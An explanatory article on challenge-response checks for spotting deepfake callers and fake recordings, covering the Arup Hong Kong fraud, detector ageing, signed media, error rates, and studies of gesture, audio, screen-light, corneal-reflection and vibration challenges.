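# Challenge-response methods for proving that people and recordings are real

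## What a challenge can prove that inspecting a picture cannot

In a challenge-response check, a verifier sends an unpredictable request and accepts only a reply that fits it. Computer systems have long used such checks to log people in. Now that generative models can produce convincing faces and voices, researchers and police forces also use them to decide whether the person on a call or the scene in a photograph is real. Related defences rely on other things that a forger should be unable to supply, such as a signature made inside a camera, a word agreed in advance or a credential certifying that its holder is one living person. The alternative to all of these is artifact detection, which means judging a recording fake from traces left by the model that produced it.

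A fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024 shows why the difference matters. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, got an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office, inviting him to a video conference about confidential transactions. He set aside his suspicions and sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee discovered the fraud only by checking with head office. Police told journalists that everyone else on the call was an impersonation, according to Hong Kong Free Press (HKFP, 2024).

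The case has a reputation as a success for live deepfakes. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, for instance, cite it while describing the threat from real-time face swaps. The police account is rather different. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the legislature from June 2024, the Secretary for Security explained that police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the officer. The recording could not interact with anyone. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. So a request that needed an answer on screen would have gone unanswered. (Whether the employee would have insisted on an answer is another matter, since a bad connection makes a good excuse.)

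"Was that call real?" turns out to hide four questions:

- **Is someone live?** In the Hong Kong call, nobody was. A single unexpected question tests this.
- **Did a sensor record this?** Cameras had recorded the public clips, but no camera recorded the meeting that the employee watched. Signed cameras, which attach a verifiable record to each picture, address this question.
- **Is this the person I know?** The call to head office settled this one, a week too late.
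- **Is this a distinct human?** The employee saw several colleagues, all of them the work of the same fraudsters. Online, the equivalent is one party that opens many accounts, and personhood credentials are meant to prevent it.

Passing a check for one property, such as liveness, does not establish others, such as identity. An impostor using a real-time face swap to pose as a chief financial officer is live but is not that officer. A recording of an old interview with the real officer is not live, even though it came from a real camera. One person with forty accounts can pass a liveness check on every one, so the check does not show that the accounts belong to different people.

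### Why inspection ages

Most artifact detectors are neural networks trained on examples of real and fake media. They learn whatever separates the two in their training set, which means the traces of particular generators. A new generator may leave fainter or different traces, giving the detector little evidence to use. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) object that such methods assume fakes will not get much better, even though they keep improving.

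A score called AUC measures the effect. It is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine clips score 0.6 and 0.2. The fake has the higher score in three of the four possible fake-genuine pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

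In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, on short silent clips of one person speaking. Of these clips, 271 were real and 2,420 came from seven recent video generators. The detector that did best on an earlier benchmark, with an AUC of 0.943, scored 0.498 on the new clips, which is no better than chance. The best of the nine scored 0.697. Human volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They caught only about a quarter of one generator's fakes, roughly the same rate at which they called real clips fake.

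However, the generators in that test were not only newer but also produced whole synthetic scenes, whereas the older material had altered faces, so the drop does not measure the effect of age alone. Shykula and colleagues also retrained the strongest detector on clips from a single new generator. Its mean AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.823, barely changed, or fell to 0.723, depending on which generator they chose.

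Still images show a similar pattern. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and most were right about half the time. One of them, AIDE, called almost every image real, correctly passing 99.3% of the real images but catching only 0.1% of the generated ones. After retraining on 12,660 of the new images, it reached 87.1% accuracy, and the best detector in the study reached 88.5%. So detectors can learn the new traces once somebody has collected samples, but even the best one misjudged about one image in nine.

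At least one detector has aged slowly. *FOX*, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had a mean AUC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024, a mild decline. Ageing still seems to be a strong tendency, but its speed varies a lot between detectors, and a verifier can't know during a call whether the detector was trained on the caller's generator. Better detectors don't entirely remove the problem either. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining misses do more damage.

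### The exchange, step by step

A challenge works differently because the verifier chooses something that the forger did not know beforehand. The exchange has four steps.

1. **Request.** The verifier picks a challenge at random and sends it.
2. **Response.** The prover, the party that must supply the proof, does something that depends on that particular challenge.
3. **Deadline.** The verifier notes when the response arrives and discards a late one.
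4. **Check.** The verifier tests whether the response fits the challenge and whether it came from the right source.

In the original, cryptographic form, the prover combines the challenge with a secret and sends back the result. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the exchange this way. Passing shows that the prover possesses and controls the secret. On a video call, the response may be a turn of the head, which makes the check much looser.

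The exchange adds freshness, the property that the response was made after the challenge was sent. If the verifier sends a random six-digit number and a signed copy comes back eight seconds later, the prover almost certainly made the signature within those eight seconds. The degree of certainty depends on how many challenges were possible. A forger who guesses a six-digit number in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Three head turns, each in one of four directions, allow only 64 sequences, so a prepared video would match by luck one time in 64.

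A challenge should also never repeat. A value that a protocol uses only once is usually called a nonce. NIST treats uniqueness and unpredictability as separate requirements, since a nonce can be unique and still predictable, like a counter that goes up by one each time.

*RFC 9334*, an IETF internet standards document on how devices prove their state to one another, includes an example of how to check a deadline. The party relying on a result measures the time between receiving the nonce and acting on the result. If that time is below a set threshold, the result counts as fresh. Because one party takes both readings, nobody has to synchronise clocks.

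Requiring a fresh response prevents replay, the reuse of an old response. It does much less against relay, in which the forger passes the live challenge to someone who can answer it and sends back their answer, because that answer is also new. A tight deadline helps only if relaying takes noticeably longer than answering directly, and over an ordinary internet call it may not.

A fresh response also doesn't prove who is speaking. Yasur and colleagues discuss an earlier test that asked callers to read a displayed text aloud, on the assumption that no forger could produce the target's voice in time. They argue that once voice conversion ran in real time, an impostor could read the text and let the software change the voice.

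### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key and uses it to compute a value from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value against the file, and the check fails if even one bit of the signed data has changed. A successful check therefore shows that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly this data.

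A signature does not show when it was made. NIST notes that signatures give no protection against replay. For example, a photograph that a camera signed last year still verifies today. Having the prover sign the challenge along with everything else solves this, because the signature then covers a value that did not exist until the verifier sent it. A signature also does not show that the content is true. Young and colleagues explain that a valid signed record on a picture means the picture is unchanged since signing, but that the claims in the record may still be wrong. How much to believe those claims therefore depends on the signer.

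A public key is only a long number, so the verifier also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain person, company or device, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority. Another authority may certify that authority's own key, and so on, forming a chain. The chain must end at what NIST's *Glossary* calls a trust anchor, a key that the verifier trusts because it was built into the hardware or software, or arrived by some other secure route.

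Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate, for example after someone has stolen the private key. It protects nobody until the owner notices the theft, the authority learns of it and the verifier updates its revocation list. Young and colleagues describe a scenario in which a forger uses a stolen certificate to sign a generated image as if a camera had taken it. The cryptography works correctly whether or not the validator's list is current. A validator with an up-to-date list declines to vouch for the image, but one with an outdated list displays it as a genuine photograph.

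### Counting the errors

A signature check gives a yes or a no, but checks on faces and voices give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system treats a user as an attacker. With any threshold, the system will mistake some genuine users for attackers and some attackers for genuine users. In the terms of ISO/IEC (2017), the earlier edition of the international standard for testing liveness checks, the first mistake is a "false positive", which is the reverse of what readers who think of a positive as a pass would expect.

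Two common measures are less ambiguous. APCER is the share of presentation attacks, such as masks or photos held up to the camera, that a check wrongly accepts. BPCER is the share of genuine users that it wrongly rejects. Firc and colleagues ran 108 live sessions, 72 with a face swap and 36 genuine. They reported an APCER of 2.8% (2 of 72 attacks accepted) and a BPCER of 11.1% (4 of 36 genuine sessions rejected). These counts are so small that one more missed attack would have raised the APCER to 4.2%.

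Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing detectors but not much use for predicting results at a particular service. Neither rate accounts for how common attacks are. Suppose a service with these rates handles 10,000 attempts, of which 10 are attacks. It would stop nearly all 10 but also turn away about 1,100 honest users, so more than 99% of its rejections would be mistakes.

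### From scene to viewer

Where a fake enters matters as much as how good it looks. Every recording or call travels the same path:

scene → sensor → software → verifier → viewer

| Stage | What happens | How a fake gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A person or event is in front of the camera or microphone | Presentation attack: a photo, screen, mask or robot face in front of a genuine sensor. Recapture: a real camera films a screen or print |
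| Sensor | Light or sound becomes data | A genuine sensor faithfully records a false scene |
| Software | Drivers, apps and networks carry the data | Injection attack: false data takes the place of the sensor's output |
| Verifier | A person or program checks the response or signature | The check covers only what the software delivered |
| Viewer | Someone sees the result, perhaps after reposting | Later editing: someone alters the file or strips its signed record |

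On a private call, the verifier and the viewer are usually the same person. With a news photograph, there may be several companies between them, and someone can also edit the photograph before it is checked.

Presentation attacks and recapture both put a fake in front of the sensor, but for different purposes. In a presentation attack, the forger wants to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor now, while in recapture the forger wants to get a real camera's signature onto a picture of a fake. Injection bypasses the sensor, so a buyer can't judge how well a system resists it from a test of how well the system spots masks and printed photos. ISO/IEC (2023), the current edition of the testing standard, covers only attacks at the capture device. Firc and colleagues use the standard's error measures but acknowledge that their face swaps, which they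 injected as a false camera stream, fall outside its scope.

A signature protects data only from the moment of signing. If the sensor signs, an injected stream lacks the signature, but an app further along the path may sign injected data. Neither arrangement stops recapture, because the false scene is in front of the lens before anything is signed.

### What must the forger lack?

Every challenge-response method depends on the forger lacking something: rendering skill, speed, a physical object, a key, a secret, or a second human body. Defences that depend on the first two have to keep up as generative models get better and faster. The other four fail in older ways, when people steal objects or keys, let secrets slip, or hire someone else.

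Advice to the public tends to mix these together. In 2024 the Hong Kong police suggested asking a caller to turn their head up, down, left or right and watching for anything abnormal, which relies on poor rendering. They also suggested testing the caller through the content of the conversation, which relies on the forger lacking some knowledge, and confirming requests for money with a phone call, which relies on the forger not also controlling the phone line. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, later passed on police tips that include a code word agreed in advance, which requires no judgement about the picture. Any of these would probably have been enough against the recording used on Arup's employee, but the head turn is the weakest of them against a live impostor with a good face swap.

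The head turn is weaker because, although the request is random, the verdict still depends on looking for flaws. Quite a few challenge methods work this way. Yasur and colleagues designed theirs so that the task would distort the fake and make passive detection easier. Firc and colleagues used one unchanged artifact detector throughout their sessions; its AUC was 0.878 while users held still and 0.988 averaged over the gestures that followed. The gestures helped by making the generator's mistakes easier to see, though the test had only six volunteers and two face-swap tools. If a generator stops making those mistakes, the detector will have nothing to find, even though the request is still unpredictable and the answer still fresh.

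## Asking a caller to perform an action

The simplest challenge on a video call is a request to move. The caller turns sideways, covers an eye or presses a finger into one cheek, and the verifier watches for the face to smear or slip. On the phone, the caller might whisper or hum. Honest callers can do most of these things in a few seconds. An impostor using a live face or voice swap is also a real person who can do them, so the check works only if the software fails to reproduce the action convincingly.

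### Why a swap might break

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes a live face swap as a chain of steps repeated for every frame. The software finds the face in the webcam picture, marks key points such as the corners of the eyes, and straightens the face. A neural network then draws the target's face in the same pose. Finally, the software blends the new face into the impostor's head and adjusts its colour to match. Each step works best on the sort of picture it was trained on. A hand across the eyes hides key points, a finger pressed into the cheek makes a dent that the points don't record, and a sudden flash disrupts the colour matching.

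Asking a caller to turn their head can expose a face swap if the footage used to train it lacks that angle. Mittal and colleagues trained four versions of a swap, each on video of a person looking in only one direction (left, right, up or down). Each version worked well over a limited range of poses, while a fifth, trained on all the directions, handled all of them. So someone with few profile pictures online should be harder to impersonate in profile than someone with many, such as a film star.

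Voice converters have a similar weakness. Yasur and colleagues point out that developers tune them for ordinary speech, which has different acoustic properties from singing or clapping. An impostor can often find recordings of the target talking, but seldom of the target humming a particular tune.

In *DF-Captcha*, Mirsky (2022) turned this into a proposal for a call-screening app. When a call looks suspicious, the app plays the caller a recorded request and examines only the few seconds that contain the response. His suggested requests ranged from folding an ear to spilling water. The evidence at that stage was thin. A tool that animated a single photograph ran smoothly while the face stayed frontal, but the image distorted badly when the user tried some of the actions. That September, Fortune (2022) published similar suggestions for the public, including a full turn to the side, which hides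 half of the points that the software tracks.

### D-CAPTCHA's four tests

An impostor who is asked to perform an action could ignore the request, or switch off the voice converter and answer in his own voice. Neither response would contain any distortion to detect, so D-CAPTCHA, the phone system that Mirsky then built with Yasur and colleagues, applies four tests to each response.

| Test | What it asks | How the system checks |
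|---|---|---|
| Realism | Does the response sound natural? | An artifact detector scores the distortion |
| Identity | Is this still the voice from before the challenge? | A voice-recognition model compares the response with a recording of the caller giving their name |
| Task | Did the caller do what the system asked? | A classifier listens for that particular task |
| Time | Did the response start promptly? | The system measures the delay after a tone and allows about one second |

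The caller must pass all four tests. The identity test only establishes that the voice has not changed, so the person receiving the call still has to listen to the recorded name and decide whether to accept it. The time test allows a delay of about a second, and Yasur and colleagues define a real-time fake as one with a delay of no more than a second. They did not evaluate the time test, but it should stop an impostor who needs to prepare audio offline, though not one whose converter works in real time.

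For the other three tests, 20 volunteers recorded ordinary speech and nine kinds of response, such as singing and coughing. The researchers ran the recordings through a voice converter afterwards, so no impostor faced the system live. On ordinary speech, the best detector caught 66% of the fakes when set to flag 1% of the real clips, with 71% accuracy. With challenges, the three models together caught 89% to 100% of the fakes, with 91% to 100% accuracy, depending on the task. Each model was allowed to reject 1% of honest callers, so the three together could have rejected up to 3%. They actually rejected between zero and 2.3%.

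That comparison sets three models against one, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the challenge making the fake sound worse. The scores for the realism test alone are mixed. Clapping while talking lowered one detector's AUC from 0.952 on ordinary speech to 0.538, but raised another's from 0.949 to 0.978. Coughing lowered the second detector's AUC to 0.833.

The identity test did well except on humming and coughing, which carry little of a speaker's identity. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) reported that specially altered audio could fool the automated checks and that retraining made them more robust.

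### Larger collections of faces and voices

GOTCHA was the first large test on video. Mittal, Hegde and Memon filmed 47 people sitting normally and performing eight challenges, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand and sticking out the tongue. They then used three face-swapping or animation tools to put each person's face onto the others, which brought the collection to 56,247 clips.

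Forty-three volunteers who had passed a screening test watched 150 of the clips. They separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.886 and an accuracy of 81.2%. Challenges raised the "degradation" scores they gave the more convincing of the two swaps by 25%, but also raised the scores for genuine people by 12%. A flash of light was especially confusing because it made some real faces look fake.

Two existing deepfake detectors performed at or near chance on the collection, with AUCs of 0.500 and 0.537. Mittal and colleagues suspected that the challenges produced artifacts that were missing from the detectors' training data, and trained their own scoring model, which reached 0.801. Even that figure is generous, because most of the faces were also in the model's training data, and because the model scores a clip by comparing it with a genuine recording of the target doing the same action, which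 a bank wouldn't have for a new customer.

Of all the challenges, putting a hand over the face best helped both the volunteers and the software detect face swaps. The hand often vanished behind the swapped face.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, returned to phone calls with 100 speakers and 20 audio challenges. The speakers made 18,600 recordings, which a newer voice converter turned into 1.6 million fakes. The researchers scored each clip with a simple formula:

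M = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if the clip contains the requested task and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of word information lost, and R is a naturalness rating out of 5. Suppose a caller whispers as asked, 30% of the word information is lost and the naturalness rating is 3.5. The score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2, which is under the cut-off of 0.25 that the researchers later used, so the clip counts as real. If the whisper is missing, the score rises to 0.53.

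Failing to perform the task adds 0.33 to a clip's score, which is enough by itself to mark the clip as fake. This works well against voice converters that smooth a whisper into normal speech, but it also rejects honest people who misunderstand the request. Human reviewers judged that genuine speakers did the task properly about 86% of the time, but only 43% of the time when asked to speak while holding their nose.

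The AUC was 0.56 on ordinary speech and averaged 0.887 on the ten best challenges. The 0.887 figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose those ten by their results on the same recordings. The average across everything they scored was 0.744. Talking over instrumental music (0.98) and speaking through a cupped hand (0.97) worked very well, while clapping (0.51) and coughing or whistling (0.54) barely worked.

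People then judged a harder selection of clips, in which the fakes had good sound quality and closely matched their targets. This table gives the share that they and the software got right:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Listeners alone | 72.6% |
| Listeners who could change their minds after seeing the software's verdict | 79.4% |
| Listeners, with the software overruling them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
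| Software alone | 87.7% |

The software and a human together were less accurate than the software alone, but Mittal and colleagues kept the human mainly because hanging up on a genuine customer can't be undone. Listeners switched to the software's answer 45.4% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 29.8% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

Unaided listeners' accuracy depended largely on the challenge. They correctly judged 52.2% of ordinary speech, which is close to chance, and 84.9% of speech through a cupped hand. When the software could override people's judgments, accuracy on ordinary speech was 88.4%, higher than on six of the ten challenges. This is hard to reconcile with the software's near-chance AUC on ordinary speech in the full collection.

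### The Brno sessions

The fakes in these three studies were made afterward, by processing recordings. Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology instead had people try to pass as someone else live on a webcam while the system issued requests. Their October 2026 study is the closest so far to a replication of GOTCHA with current tools.

Each of the six volunteers recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 recordings. The attacks used 24 false identities, matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group so that the swaps would not fail for trivial reasons. One of the two public swap tools uses a model trained in advance on the target, and the other works from a few photographs. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed at least five actions in random order. Separate software confirmed that each action had taken place.

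AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.988 when callers moved. The improvement was probably real for these six people, since its 95% interval ran from 0.032 to 0.161, but some of it may have come from averaging. The still score uses two seconds of video, whereas the active score combines several actions, which reduces random error whatever the caller is doing. A longer still segment would have made the comparison fairer.

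The results for single actions are less impressive:

| Action | AUC, swap from a trained model | AUC, swap from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movements look best overall, but the intervals for their gains include zero. Changing expression gave no clear benefit. Covering part of the face made the photograph-based swap *harder* to detect than sitting still did, and this was the only one of the eight comparisons with an interval that excluded zero. With eight comparisons and no correction for their number, one such result could be luck. Another plausible explanation is that the researchers ran that tool with a feature designed to leave hands in front of the face intact. They did not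 test it with the feature off, so they can't be certain the feature was responsible.

Covering the face had been the strongest challenge in GOTCHA. Four years later it was the weakest against one of two freely available tools.

Action-checking software confirms only that the caller turned their head or raised a hand, and a live face swap copies those movements from the person controlling it. Catching the swap therefore still depends on the artifact detector, so a good challenge can stop working once swaps can render the requested action without artifacts.

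The complete system, which also rejected anyone who ran out of time, was right in 94.4% of sessions. Its APCER of 2.8% and BPCER of 11.1% are rough, because even if the 36 genuine sessions had come from 36 different people, four rejections would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 25%. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. These could have included honest users the system would have rejected and attacks it would have stopped. All six volunteers belonged to one broad ethnic group, and nobody knows how the numbers would change with a more varied group or a third tool.

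### The extra second

The swaps in Brno also took longer to pass the action check. The median time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with the photograph-based swap and 4.0 with the trained-model swap. All six volunteers took longer with a swapped face. Average response time alone gave a session AUC of 0.732, well below the image detector's but better than chance.

The image was least useful for detecting attacks when callers covered part of the face, but response time separated these attacks from genuine use with an AUC of 0.800, the highest for any type of action. A verifier who used both signals might therefore recover some of the detection ability lost to the hand-handling feature.

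However, the measured time includes much more than human reaction. The caller has to read the instruction and move, and in an attack the computer also has to draw the new face and pass it through a virtual camera. A better graphics card could shorten those last two steps. If it saved half a second, the photograph-based swap would equal the genuine median. Honest callers' times also vary, and a connection that adds 0.9 seconds would make an honest caller look like the slower swap. The study avoided most of that variation because every Brno session ran on the same server. Firc and colleagues say that each service would have to do its own calibration of the signal.

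A strict deadline is hard to set because people need time to understand what to do. Drtil's *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests* describes an earlier version of the system that allowed ten seconds for each action. That is too little time to edit a convincing video of the requested action, but plenty for a live face swap with a one-second delay.

### Three fingers on an ordinary call

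Companies already use requests like these to verify customers remotely. For private calls, they seem to exist mainly as advice, and the published trials all used recruited volunteers.

The best-known example is a clip that spread widely online in early 2026. In it, Jim Browning, who infiltrates scam call centres and films the results, asks a man wearing an AI face overlay to hold three fingers in front of his face. Huntress, the security firm behind the recording, reports in *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test* that the man stalled, objected that this was too much to ask and dropped the call. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* reports instead that he tried it and his fingers warped on screen. Huntress is closer to the event, and if its version is right, the overlay was never tested and the man gave himself away by refusing.

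A refusal is still useful information, so D-CAPTCHA's task test treats silence as a failure. But honest people also refuse, particularly a finance director who gets an odd request from a junior employee. Yasur and colleagues also worry that people will ignore warning signs to avoid offending someone they know.

Specialists soon warned against relying on the trick. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, said newer real-time models had already overcome it. Creative Bloq's *Worried you're talking to an AI deepfake?* quotes Manny Ahmed of OpenOrigins, a media verification company, as saying the false confidence it gives may be worse than having no check. Both men sell alternatives, but the Brno result for covered faces also supports their warning.

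Besides head turns, Hong Kong's police have suggested having the caller move a finger across the face, as the South China Morning Post reported. The list from IFEC adds switching to another language and seeing how the caller reacts. In PITCH, speaking foreign words was one of the best challenges for software, with an AUC of 0.97, yet unaided listeners got only 58.5% of those clips right. (The police tip may still work for a different reason, if the impostor doesn't speak the language.)

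### Are challenges cheaper than generators?

Mirsky's main argument for the approach is that defenders can add new challenges much more easily than attackers can develop better generators, which keeps defenders ahead.

An impostor has to survive whatever challenges the verifier picks, because one visible failure is enough to expose the fake. In GOTCHA, Mittal and colleagues built an improved face swap using plentiful footage of the target and about three weeks of training. It handled several challenges well, especially those that covered the face, but degradation scores climbed to nearly 90% when human judges and software assessed a series of four challenges. Variety seems to make up for the weakness of individual requests, at least against that swap and the ten identities in the test.

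But impostors usually download generators instead of paying to develop them. The converter used in PITCH was openly available, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone built it to defeat challenges, yet it made six of D-CAPTCHA's nine challenges ineffective. General speech research had produced it within about a year and a half of D-CAPTCHA's publication.

Challenges also take more work for the defender than they appear to. Anyone can think of a new request, but testing whether it works takes volunteers, current attack tools and software that recognises the action. D-CAPTCHA's volunteers each spent over an hour recording. PITCH trained 18 separate task checkers and then discarded half of its 20 challenges. Much of this work needs repeating when a new generator appears, as Firc and colleagues advise. Until somebody repeats the tests, a verifier can fail to notice that a challenge has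 stopped working, because impostors who pass look just like honest callers.

Callers will also accept only a limited range of requests. The 100 PITCH speakers were mostly willing to perform the ten surviving challenges, but they had signed up for a study that involved making strange noises, so other callers may be less willing. In a survey, 25 GOTCHA participants rated the challenges that best exposed fakes as only moderately acceptable for an online meeting.

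Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues claim that some audio challenge will always defeat a voice fake because generative models do not simulate the physics of speech. This seems too strong. A voice converter only needs to produce sound that a listener or detector accepts, and the study did not include commercial voice generators. Even if the claim is true, a verifier would still need to know which challenge to use.

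Face generators are also moving away from the design that these challenges were meant to break. In 2022, Mittal, Hegde and Memon set aside diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, because none could produce high-quality fakes in real time. By October 2026, *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* was adapting diffusion-based face swapping to continuous video. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher writing for the University at Buffalo (2026), expects software to synthesize entire call participants live. Asking a caller to cover their face with a hand works partly because it can expose the join between a real hand and a generated face, and there would be no such join if one model generated both.

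A physical fake would avoid the rendering problem. Chen and Xu (2026), in *RoboFake*, consider a robot with a realistic human face in front of an ordinary camera. Because nothing is rendered, a hand passing across the face would look natural, and they predict that the robot would pass any gesture challenge it could physically perform. They expect checks for signs of a living body, such as the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in skin, to work better. They have tested neither prediction, and the robot faces in their data are plainly not human.

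## Testing a live face with light, motion and timing

In some checks, the verifier changes the caller's physical situation, perhaps by flashing colours on their screen or vibrating their phone, and confirms that the picture changes to match. The caller only has to look at the screen.

Most of these checks use light, because the verifier can partly control the light from a caller's screen. In *LiveScreen*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) used reflections from skin to check liveness in video chat. In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, Gerstner and Farid (2022) varied the display during a call and measured whether the caller's face changed as expected.

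### One exchange with screen light

1. **Pattern.** The verifier's software picks a random sequence of colours or of bright and dark screens, and shows it on the caller's display.
2. **Reflection.** The light reaches the face and bounces back to the camera within a few billionths of a second.
3. **Recovery.** Software finds the face in every frame, corrects for movement and measures the same patch of skin each time. (Some versions look for a shape reflected in the cornea, the clear front of the eye.)
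4. **Test.** The software calculates the correlation between what the screen showed and what the camera saw. A correlation of 1 means that they rose and fell together, and 0 means that they had no linear relationship. Below a set threshold, the caller fails.

The signal can be small. In this invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 1:

| Screen | Bright | Dark | Dark | Bright | Bright | Dark | Correlation |
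|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cheek | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Swapped cheek | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0 |

The real cheek changes by only a few hundredths, but at the right moments. In practice, a sequence of six flashes would be too easy to guess. In *Face Flashing*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) calculated that ten flashes in eight possible colours give more than a billion sequences.

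Tang and colleagues also explain why the verifier needn't know the caller's skin tone. For one colour at one point on the face, the camera's reading is roughly

I = E × R

where E is the light arriving and R is the share that the skin reflects. R stays the same when the screen changes, so the ratio between two readings equals the ratio between the two amounts of light. The same equation helps with shape. Under even light, differences between points on the face come from R, which in their simplified model includes the effect of the nose and eye sockets. A flat screen or printed photograph gives a different pattern.

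Testing a face with flashing colours interrupts a meeting and warns an impostor that a test is under way. Choi (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, instead used the light from whatever the verifier was already sharing, such as lecture slides. The method used a separate model for each of four participants, so it seems better suited to regular colleagues than to strangers. Slides are also less random than a sequence made for the test, and an impostor might have seen them before.

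### Racing the reflection

Tang and colleagues wanted a stricter time limit than any gesture allows. They argued that people take a long and variable time to nod or smile, which gives a computer enough time to forge the response. Skin reflects light almost instantly, so any measurable delay must come from equipment.

The researchers measured the delay using the fact that an ordinary screen redraws its picture line by line and an ordinary camera reads its sensor the same way. If the screen shows a green band on a red background, the band affects only the parts of the photograph that the camera is reading at that moment, so a late reflection affects the wrong parts. With a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, they estimated that a genuine response could be at most 1/480 of a second late, or about 2 milliseconds.

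In the trials, 174 people held phones up to their faces. A check of facial shape wrongly rejected 75 of 3,000 real frames (2.5%) and accepted none of 3,000 frames filmed from other screens. Accuracy was 99.83% when people stood still in steady light and 97.33% when they walked outside at night. It fell to 60% under the most violent shaking. In a separate timing trial, a laptop displaying its own webcam picture took visibly longer to return the colours than a mirror did. None of the trials included a live face swap.

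The two-millisecond limit also depends on a trustworthy camera and display. Tang and colleagues had cash machines and door locks in mind, and warned against assuming that an ordinary phone is trustworthy. On a video call, the impostor usually owns the computer, so he may control the clock as well as the picture.

### A triangle in the eye

The cornea is a small curved mirror, so it can reflect a whole shape. *Apple in my eyes (AIME)* (2021) used these reflections for liveness checks on phones. Guo, Wang and Lyu tried them on video calls in *Detection of Real-Time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022).

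In one method, the host briefly shows a simple shape on a white background. Software crops the iris from the caller's picture and converts it to black and white. It then slides copies of the shape over the iris at several sizes and keeps the highest correlation. A real eye should reflect the shape, while a generated eye shouldn't.

The reflected shape covers very few pixels. Guo and colleagues estimated that if a caller sits 30 centimetres from the screen and has a webcam with 720 lines, the reflection of a shape 14.5 centimetres tall would cover about 256 pixels, or 16 by 16. In their formula, the reflection's height shrinks with roughly the square of the distance, so at 60 centimetres it would be about four pixels by four, barely enough to tell a triangle from a diamond.

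The study tested two users on Zoom, both about 30 centimetres away. The shapes appeared in the real eyes, while the correlation was almost zero for fakes from two live tools, Avatarify and DeepFaceLive, which is good evidence that those tools did not reproduce the pattern. The results are little guide to how often the method would reject honest callers, because the study had only two users and reported no error rates. The software also took four seconds to process one frame.

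Because an impostor could prepare for a fixed shape, Guo and colleagues suggested using random patterns, or text giving the meeting's date and time. But the date and time are predictable, and legible text would be hard to fit into 256 pixels. Several random shapes in a row would probably work better.

### Shaking the phone

In *Shaking the Fake*, Xie and Luo (2024) disturbed the camera instead of changing the light. Their software vibrates the caller's phone in a random rhythm for about four seconds. The phone moves by about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, and the lens can't refocus quickly enough, so edges in the picture soften while the phone vibrates and sharpen when it stops.

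The sharpness of a real face changes with this rhythm, but a face swap redraws the face and usually loses these slight changes. The software measures the sharpness of several small patches in each frame, avoiding the eyes and eyebrows because people blink and frown. It then filters out changes that don't fit the rhythm, and a small neural network classifies the face as real or swapped.

Xie and Luo recorded 15 people on eight models of phone and made fakes from the recordings with five face-swap tools. The vibration test's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 98.8% across the tools and was highest for DeepFaceLive, the only tool whose fakes they had used for training. On fakes from one of the other tools, an ordinary artifact detector did slightly better than the vibration test (96.4% against 95.4%).

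Those figures may be too high. The researchers cut ten four-second clips from each 20-second recording, so many of the clips must overlap. They chose training clips at random, which could have put the same footage into both training and testing.

The test conditions were also favourable. Each phone stood in a holder 20 centimetres from the face, filmed in high definition and magnified the picture twofold. Accuracy dropped to 58% when someone held the phone by hand, but moving the measured patches with the outline of the face raised it to 92%. Accuracy also fell sharply at resolutions below 1920 by 1080, because shrinking a picture blurs it more than the vibration does.

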